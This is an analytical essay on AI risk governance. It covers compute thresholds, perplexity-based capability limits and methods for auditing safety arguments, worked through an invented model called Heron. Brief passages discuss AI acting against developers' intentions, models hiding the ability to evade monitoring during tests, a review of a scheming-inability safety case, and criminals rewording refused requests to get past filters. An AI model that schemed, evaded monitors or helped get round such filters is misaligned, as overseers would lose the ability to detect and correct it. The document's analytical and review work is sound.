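The EU Act's preamble counts the computing power used for activities meant to improve a model before its release, including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The Commission's guidelines follow the same principle. By that standard, the model in the second and third rows is above the threshold. The preamble does not mention distillation. A teacher's answers are a kind of synthetic data, so the computing power used to produce them should count, but the preamble leaves open whether the teacher's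 own training should count too. SB 53 counts the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications", but does not mention synthetic data.

New York's legislature chose a separate cutoff for distillation in the version of its law that it passed in June 2025. That version covered a student of a frontier model if the computing for the student cost more than $5 million. In its guidelines, the EU also chose a cutoff for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third as much computation as the original training.

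### The value judgment in a cutoff

Even perfect knowledge of how computation relates to danger would not determine where to put a threshold. Suppose that regulating a safe model needlessly costs *c*, that failing to regulate a dangerous one costs *m*, and that *p* is the probability that a model is dangerous. Regulating has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*, and not regulating has an expected cost of *p* × *m*. Regulation is the cheaper choice when

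*p > c / (c + m)*

If missing a dangerous model is four times as bad as regulating a safe one, duties should apply to models with more than a 20% probability of being dangerous. If it is 20 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 5%.

Two legislators could agree that a model trained with 10²⁵ operations has about a 5% chance of being dangerous, and one trained with 10²⁶ a 20% chance, and still choose different thresholds. One who thinks missing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as regulating a safe one would choose the EU's threshold, and one who thinks it is four times as bad would choose California's. They could also agree about how bad each mistake is and choose different thresholds because they disagree about the probabilities. Readers can't tell from the figure in the statute which kind of disagreement is behind it. Likewise, Biden's lower threshold for biological models could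 reflect a belief that they would do more harm, or that they become dangerous with less training.

The formula assumes that regulation prevents all the harm from a dangerous model. If it prevents only half, *m* / 2 replaces *m*, and the two cutoffs rise from 20% and 5% to 33% and 9%.

The result is also very sensitive to *m* when the harm is a catastrophe. At $8.75 million per life, the 2.5 million deaths in Righetti's central estimate for an epidemic come to about $22 trillion. If needless regulation costs $22 million, the cutoff is a probability of one in a million. Almost any model might exceed that, and nobody can use a model's training compute to tell one in a million from one in 100,000.

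### The argument from inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner made a general version of this argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

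Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let others act on it, since the same batch of vaccine might be safe enough for animals but not for children. On this view, AI researchers would estimate *p* and legislators would supply *c* and *m*. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that 5% is the right figure, and has had to decide that the evidence for it was good enough. In 1960, Isaac Levi argued instead that scientists can commit themselves to science's own standards of evidence, without weighing the practical consequences of error in each case.

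Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to choices that scientists make before they reach a conclusion. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), she describes how pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers from a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and counted different numbers of cancers. Treating borderline slides as cancerous leads to more false alarms about dioxin, while treating them as harmless means missing more real dangers. Deciding whether a teacher model's training counts toward a student model's total is a similar choice, although it looks like bookkeeping. Douglas thinks values can help decide how much evidence is enough but shouldn't replace evidence.

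Gregor Betz's *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) objects that scientists can avoid many of these judgments by reporting their uncertainty openly. They might report that the probability lies between 1% and 20%, a range wide enough that no one seriously doubts it. This is good advice for anyone who briefs a legislature, because it leaves the value judgment to people whom voters can remove. But the legislature can't put the range into a statute, because a developer needs to know whether the law applies, and the range extends both below and above the 5% cutoff.

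### A cheap filter that misses some dangers

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute only as a first filter. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, when there is nothing yet to test. The calculation costs almost nothing, outsiders can check it against records of chip use, and more compute has generally produced more capable models. The vast majority of developers fall far below the threshold and can ignore the law. Heim and Koessler want regulators to examine the models above it more closely and base the heavier duties on what they find.

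The cost formula supports a lower threshold for this purpose. If a closer look costs a tenth as much as the full duties and a missed danger costs 20 times as much as those duties, *m* is 200 times *c* and the cutoff drops from 5% to 0.5%. A later test can clear a safe model that was flagged by mistake, but regulators may never test a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold to work. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model it made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming, though by the standard formula, training V3 had taken a third of the computation set as the EU threshold.

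Better software also makes a fixed threshold more permissive every year. If developers learn to do three times as much with the same computation each year, after three years a model trained with just under 10²⁵ operations will be as capable as one that would originally have needed 2.7 × 10²⁶, or 27 times as many. With the fivefold yearly improvement that Kwa assumes, the figure is 1.25 × 10²⁷. Neither law counts the computation that a model uses after its release, although reasoning models often do better when they can work on a problem for longer.

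These are strong arguments against treating a model below the threshold as safe, but weaker ones against the filter itself, because a law can supplement it. The EU Act, for example, lets the Commission add smaller models, though this only helps if someone notices them.

### Perplexity as an alternative

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders suggested a measure that would take better software into account. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. The measure comes from the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens that actually come next:

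*loss = −average of ln(probability of the actual next token)*

*perplexity = e^loss*

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity is better, and it reflects improvements from better training methods even when the model uses no more computation.

On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They wanted the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not propose a value for it,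 or say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Perplexity scores would be difficult to compare across companies. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports publishing the scores but points out that they depend on how a developer divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 500. A model that divides the passage into 250 tokens has an average loss of 2.0 and a perplexity of 7.4, while one that divides it into 200 has an average loss of 2.5 and a perplexity of 12.2. A shared limit would need a shared text and a correction for differences in how models divide it.

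Perplexity also covers only pretraining. Zvi notes that on OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2's perplexity was only a little better than that of GPT-4, from almost three years earlier, although OpenAI had introduced reasoning models in between. A limit just beyond GPT-4's perplexity would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress over those years. OpenAI acknowledges that it measured perplexity on a small amount of text, so the graph may not be exact.

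In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best models in the group (95% interval 35% to 75%). If that pattern held under a limit, a year's progress would take about 1.9 years (1.3 to 2.9 using the ends of the interval). Ivanov doubts that the pattern would reliably apply to the leading companies, especially once a limit gave them a reason to put all their effort into other methods.

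Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's pretraining losses and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. 凤凰网 reports his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would stop the weaker model first.

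Kaplan also objects that a company could easily make its loss look worse without making its model less capable. He expects a limit on pretraining to push companies toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

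Kaplan would track loss together with a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers that a limit is meant to prevent, but they require more judgment than counting operations does. Someone has to decide how to combine different abilities into one score, and a model that can evade monitoring might also hide that ability in a test. Staff surveys and controlled trials give conflicting estimates of how much AI speeds up even programming, which is only part of research.

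## How a reviewer can find the judgments in a risk argument

The critics in these cases mostly relied on simple checks. Ho and Berg multiplied a control group's score by five and saw that no one could reach the cutoff, and titotal read the AI 2027 code and ran the model backward. A reviewer can apply checks like these to any risk argument, in this order:

1. List every number and modeling choice, including what the model leaves out.
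2. Trace each one to a measurement, a derivation or a person.
3. Check that the code uses what the text describes.
4. Enter absurd inputs and see whether the output makes sense.
5. Find the break-even value of each judgment parameter.
6. Swap the functional form for another plausible one.
7. Ask what anyone changed after the model first ran.
8. Have outsiders set the decisive values without seeing the original ones.

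Recruiting outsiders costs the most, so it comes last, when the reviewer knows which values are decisive.

### An invented safety argument

A company publishes this argument for releasing an AI model called Heron:

> Heron could help criminals break into hospitals' computer systems. Such attacks cost hospitals $40 million a year. In a controlled trial, Heron made participants 1.5 times as likely to succeed. Our filters block 95% of harmful requests. The expected extra damage is therefore $1 million a year, with a 90% range of $0.6 million to $1.4 million from 100,000 simulated outcomes. This is far below our limit of $5 million, so Heron is safe to release.

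The company used this formula:

*extra damage = yearly damage × (uplift − 1) × share of requests that get past the filters*

The arithmetic is correct, since $40 million × 0.5 × 0.05 is $1 million. The first three steps, which require the company's records and spreadsheet, produce these findings.

| In the argument | Where it came from | Hidden judgment |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | A survey found $80 million, and the spreadsheet halves it | Losses have halved since the survey |
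| 1.5 times | 600 volunteers did practice exercises; 40% succeeded without Heron and 60% with it | Criminals attacking real hospitals would gain as much |
| 95% | Employees wrote 1,000 test requests and sent each one once | Criminals write similar requests and give up after one refusal |
| The formula | An analyst chose it | Heron attracts no new criminals and makes no attack more damaging |
| The 90% range | The simulation varied only the uplift, from about 1.3 to 1.7 | The other inputs are exactly right |
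| $5 million | The board chose it | This much extra damage is acceptable |

As an absurd input, the reviewer supposes that each criminal rewords a refused request a million times. Nearly all the criminals should eventually get help, which would bring the extra damage close to $20 million. But the company's estimate stays at $1 million because its formula doesn't include the number of tries.

With the other inputs unchanged, the extra damage reaches $5 million only if hospitals lose $200 million a year, if the filters block just 75% of requests, or if the uplift is 3.5. The trial could not have produced that break-even uplift, because 40% of the volunteers succeeded without Heron, and 3.5 times 40% is 140%. So no result of the trial could have stopped the release, which is the same problem as with Anthropic's upper cutoffs.

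Next, the reviewer tries a formula that allows for repeated tries. If each try has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filters, then after *n* tries

*share of criminals who get help = 1 − 0.95ⁿ*

Five tries give 23% and $4.5 million in extra damage, and six give 26% and $5.3 million, so the break-even value is six tries. This formula may overstate the danger, because a filter that refuses one wording will often refuse the next. But the company's formula is right only if trying again never helps.

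When the reviewer asks about later changes, the analyst explains that the first run gave $2 million, and that they then halved the yearly damage because hospitals now keep better backups. That may be a good reason, but nobody at the company looked for reasons to raise the figure.

The number of tries is now the decisive value. The reviewer asks three specialists in computer crime how many times a criminal would try, without showing them the company's figures or its limit. They answer 3, 10 and 30, which give $2.9 million, $8.0 million and $15.7 million. Without the analyst's halving, all three results would exceed the limit.

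Here is the argument again with its judgments showing:

> Heron could help criminals break into hospitals' computer systems. We put the yearly cost of such attacks at $40 million, half of what a survey found, because our analyst believes that better backups have since cut losses. Heron made volunteers 1.5 times as likely to succeed at practice exercises. We assume that it would help criminals as much, without attracting new criminals or making each attack more damaging. Our filters block 95% of our own test requests on the first try, but we have not tested repeated tries. If criminals try once, we expect $1 million of extra damage a year. If they try six times, with the same chance of getting through each time, we expect $5.3 million, which is above the $5 million limit our board chose. Three outside specialists guessed that criminals would try 3, 10 and 30 times, so we cannot yet say that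 Heron is within the limit.

### Sensitivity auditing

Analysts in other fields have developed tools for many of these steps. One is sensitivity auditing, a checklist by Andrea Saltelli and colleagues that extends sensitivity analysis. Before measuring which inputs matter, for example with Sobol indices, an analyst has to decide which inputs are uncertain and how far each could vary. An opponent can dispute those decisions, so an auditor examines them too, along with the model's purpose. *Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) explains the checklist's seven rules, which the table applies to Heron.

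| Rule | What it would catch |
|---|---|
| Watch for mathematics used as rhetoric | 100,000 simulated outcomes make a product of three numbers look thorough |
| Hunt for assumptions | Criminals try only once |
| Look for hidden or exaggerated uncertainty | The simulation varies one input |
| Find sensitive assumptions before critics do | The company could have found the six-try break-even value itself |
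| Be transparent | The halving appears only in the spreadsheet |
| "Do the right sums, not just the sums right" | The damage figure counts hospitals' money but not harm to patients |
| Analyze uncertainty and sensitivity thoroughly | Nobody varied all the inputs together |

A reviewer could follow all eight steps and still not notice that the calculation leaves out the patients, because every number might be accurate for the question the company chose. Lo Piano and colleagues want auditors to ask who stands to lose from a decision and whether the calculation includes them.

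They apply the rules to PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds whose organizers rank countries by average score. The organizers publish a standard error for each country's score, but this leaves out other reasons a ranking might change. In past rounds, some countries excluded more than the designers' limit of 5% of potential participants, such as pupils with special needs or recent immigrants. With all the uncertainties included, an honest result might be that a country ranks between fifth and twentieth. The test also treats education mainly as a means to economic growth, which is a value judgment that a standard error can't reflect.

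### Grading where a number came from

In 1990, Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz introduced NUSAP, a notation that records a number's origins alongside the number. The name stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Heron's uplift might be written as "1.5; times the success rate without Heron; 1.3 to 1.7; optimistic; 2, 4, 3, 0". "Optimistic" is a reviewer's overall opinion of the estimate, and the last four digits are pedigree scores, which grade how people produced it.

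A guide from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, includes a pedigree matrix for emissions data. In shortened form, it works like this:

| Score | Closeness to the quantity wanted | Evidence | Method | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exact measure | Controlled experiments, large samples | Best practice in an established field | Same quantity, over a long period |
| 3 | Good fit | Field data, small samples | Reliable and common | Closely related quantity, over a shorter period |
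| 2 | Correlated but different | Modeled or indirect data | Acceptable, but experts disagree on its reliability | Measurements not independent |
| 1 | Weakly correlated | Educated guess | Preliminary | Weak and very indirect |
| 0 | No clear relation | Crude speculation | No visible rigor | None |

Heron's uplift gets 2 for closeness because practice exercises differ from real attacks, 4 for a large controlled trial, 3 for method, and 0 for independent checking because there was none. The total is 9 of 16 possible points, or 56%. On the same scale, and in the same order, a reviewer might give the filters' 95% figure 1, 4, 2 and 0, or 44%, and the $40 million figure 3, 1, 1 and 0, or 31%.

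PBL recommends plotting each input's pedigree against its influence on the result, since the input with the lowest score isn't necessarily the most urgent one to improve. The $40 million has the weakest pedigree, but undoing the halving would raise the extra damage only to $2 million. The filters' success rate has a better pedigree, but the specialists' guesses about repeated tries raise the extra damage to as much as $15.7 million, so the company should test the success rate first.

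The scores are opinions too, and another reviewer might give the filter test a 3 for closeness. PBL therefore suggests a diagram that shows, for each criterion, the lowest and highest scores from a group of experts, so that an average doesn't hide their disagreement.

### Writing assumptions down

Tracing a number is much easier if the analysts recorded their assumptions at the time. *The AQuA Book*, the UK government's guide to quality in analysis, recommends an assumptions log. Each entry describes an assumption, the reason for it, its reliability and its effect on the result, along with the date and who made and approved it. An entry for Heron could record the assumption that criminals try once, the increase in extra damage from $1 million to $5.3 million if they try six times, and the fact that nobody has tested the assumption. The guide recommends a similar log for decisions and requires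 a check by someone independent of the analyst.

*Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (2025) found that documentation of assumptions is usually implicit and unstructured. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one AI company 50% on this point, because the company acknowledges that its safety arguments need many assumptions but doesn't state them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) offers a workbook in which assessors record the assumptions, calculations and uncertainties behind each scenario.

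Authors can also label judgments in the text. In a 2017 guide for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser calls this "reasoning transparency". He advises authors to begin with a summary that links to the details, point out which considerations matter most, and state how confident they are in each major claim and why. The support for a claim might be a careful reading of several studies, a quick skim of one, or a vague impression from conversations. In one of his own reports, he guessed that developing a better measure of sleep would cost $2 million to $20 million, and warned that his cost figures came from vague memories and could be wrong by a factor of ten.

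Labeling every input takes work. Muehlhauser's most thorough example, a charity review by the evaluator GiveWell, has 125 endnotes, and he thinks that much detail would not be worth the effort for most authors. Labeling only the inputs that could change the conclusion takes less work, and a break-even calculation can identify them.

### Safety cases with recorded doubts

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims, each linked to evidence. In Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering, writers also record "defeaters", which are specific doubts that could undermine a claim, and try to resolve them.

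Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tested whether this method could produce a numerical level of confidence. They used part of an argument about AI-aided cyberattacks, which claims that people could detect a new type of attack and take the AI offline within seven days. For illustration, they gave its three supporting claims probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. The method offers two ways to combine them:

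*product: 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 43%*

*sum of doubts: 1 − (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 30%*

Multiplying the confidence levels gives the right overall confidence if the claims are independent. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives a minimum. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but the minimum holds even when the doubts are related, because the chance that at least one claim fails can't exceed the sum of their individual chances of failure. Adding four background assumptions, such as that the three claims together are sufficient, lowered the product to 20% and the minimum to zero. For 95% confidence in this small part of a safety case, each of the seven claims and assumptions would need about 99.3%.

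Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such high figures for claims about the future, though they found that trying to estimate confidence can improve the argument. The method also lets an analyst multiply a result by an adjustment factor or override it. A reviewer should ask about both, since either could determine the result without new evidence.

Recording doubts in words may be more useful. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a safety case whose main claim contains a target of 1 in 10,000. Two of the doubts still open in the accompanying table are that the target has no derivation and that nobody has assessed confidence in it. A reader who saw only the main claim could easily mistake 1 in 10,000 for a calculated figure.

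Outsiders can find reasons for doubt that the authors missed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers never intended. Six people worked on the review about one day a week for three months. Each read the argument alone and noted concerns before the group discussed them.

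The reviewers found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they had to choose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. DeepMind also claimed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. It labeled the support for this claim "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short analogy with human employees.

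The reviewers' counterexamples were a faulty software update by the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, and a coding error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were accidents, so they show how much damage one bad change can do, but not that someone could cause it deliberately without getting caught.

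The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model could not reliably do the test tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in actual use. They gave no probabilities because these would have been too subjective. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide on a release or only published it as research, and they held it to the stricter standard for a release.

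They recommend that reviewers work out the routes to harm, the remaining risk and the weakest parts of the argument for themselves before reading the developer's assessment. This is the same precaution as hiding Heron's figures from the specialists.

### Evidence that independent analysis exposes choices

The best evidence for bringing in outsiders comes from experiments in which many people analyze the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records of more than 2,000 players and 3,000 referees and asked whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Their estimates of the odds of a red card for dark-skinned players, compared with light-skinned players, ranged from 11% lower to almost three times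 as high, with a median of 31% higher.

The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position or league. Their expertise, their prior beliefs and other analysts' ratings of their work did not readily explain the differences in their results. Someone who read only one analysis would have seen a precise result and could not have known how much it depended on such choices.

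That question might have been unusually open to interpretation. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) reports a broader test, in which researchers reanalyzed one claim from each of 100 published studies, at least five times per claim. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. The estimated effect size was close to the original in only 34% of the reanalyses that allowed a comparison, or 57% with a tolerance four times as wide.

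The number of claims that held up depends on how many reanalysts must agree. All of them supported the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims, and a majority supported it for 80. The study may understate the disagreement, because the reanalysts knew the original result and Aczel and colleagues excluded studies whose published results they could not reproduce. AI risk arguments often have much less data to constrain the analyst, so their results could vary more.

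AI systems can now repeat such experiments cheaply. For *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI analysts run almost 5,000 analyses of three datasets, and a separate AI auditor accepted 67% of them as valid. One dataset came from METR's first trial of AI-assisted programming, and the analysts had to judge whether AI had increased the time that tasks took. The share who answered yes was 66 percentage points higher when they were encouraged to look for support than when they were told the hypothesis was implausible. The gap was at least 34 points on the other datasets, and the differences remained among the analyses that the auditor had accepted.

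Merely calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible had a modest effect. By contrast, *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found that AI analysts given opposing beliefs often reached opposing conclusions. It notes a similar pattern among human researchers who studied immigration.

These experiments also show that standard checklists can miss analytic choices. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 choices Bertran and colleagues recovered did not fit their prepared list of categories, and that one unlisted choice changed a conclusion. A reviewer listing the judgments in a risk argument should therefore start from the calculation and use a checklist only afterward, to look for omissions.

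Finding more judgments doesn't guarantee better decisions, and there are few tests of whether these tools improve decisions. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues believe their review was valuable, but they had no comparison group. The many-analyst studies measured disagreement but not what decision-makers did after learning of it. Formal checks can also fail. *The AQuA Book* describes how the UK's Department for Education made an error in school funding for 2024–25 that its quality checks missed.

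Researchers could test the eight steps directly by planting hidden judgments in invented safety arguments, giving the steps to a random half of the reviewers, and comparing how many judgments each group found and how often it recommended the right decision. For now, much of the support for the steps comes from individual cases such as AI 2027, where outside criticism led to corrections that moved one forecaster's median by more than two years, but nobody yet knows whether the later date was more accurate.

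### Objections to auditing

Reviewers who dislike a result may keep looking until they find a flaw, but leave a result they welcome unchecked. Lo Piano and colleagues observe that modelers more often hide uncertainty, but that opponents of a regulator may exaggerate it to discredit an assessment. Anthropic was selective in the other direction when it asked follow-up questions only of employees whose survey answers implied more risk. Reviewers can reduce this selectivity by choosing their checks in advance, applying them to rival estimates as well, and recording whether each judgment raises or lowers the result. For Heron, assuming one try lowers the estimated damage, while assuming that every further try is equally likely to succeed probably raises it.

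Demands for evidence can also favor whoever benefits from delay. Missing data can protect a company if a regulator has to measure every input before restricting its product, or keep a useful product off the market if the company has to measure every input before releasing it. But the eight steps only require people to identify their guesses, and an openly stated guess can justify action. For example, Heron's company could close accounts after five refused requests. If criminals couldn't open new ones, the extra damage would be at most $4.5 million under the company's other assumptions, however persistent the criminals were.

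A company that knows what reviewers look for can tailor its argument to pass. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate numerical confidence scores to make an argument look rigorous. It proposes recording the reasoning and assumptions behind each doubt, especially when someone dismisses the doubt. AI also makes it easy for a company to run many analyses and publish only a favorable one. If ten independent analyses each have a 30% chance of favoring a release, there is a 97% chance that at least one will. Bertran and colleagues therefore want researchers to disclose their prompts and report the full spread of results. Values set by outsiders are harder to manipulate if the company doesn't choose the outsiders.

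Some inputs have to stay secret because they would help attackers or competitors. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues accept this, but want developers to disclose that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, give trusted reviewers controlled access to it. Without such access, reviewers can reach only limited conclusions, as in the outside review of Mythos 5.1. But much of what a reader needs is safe to publish. Heron's company could keep its 1,000 test requests secret and still disclose that its own employees wrote them and sent each one only once.
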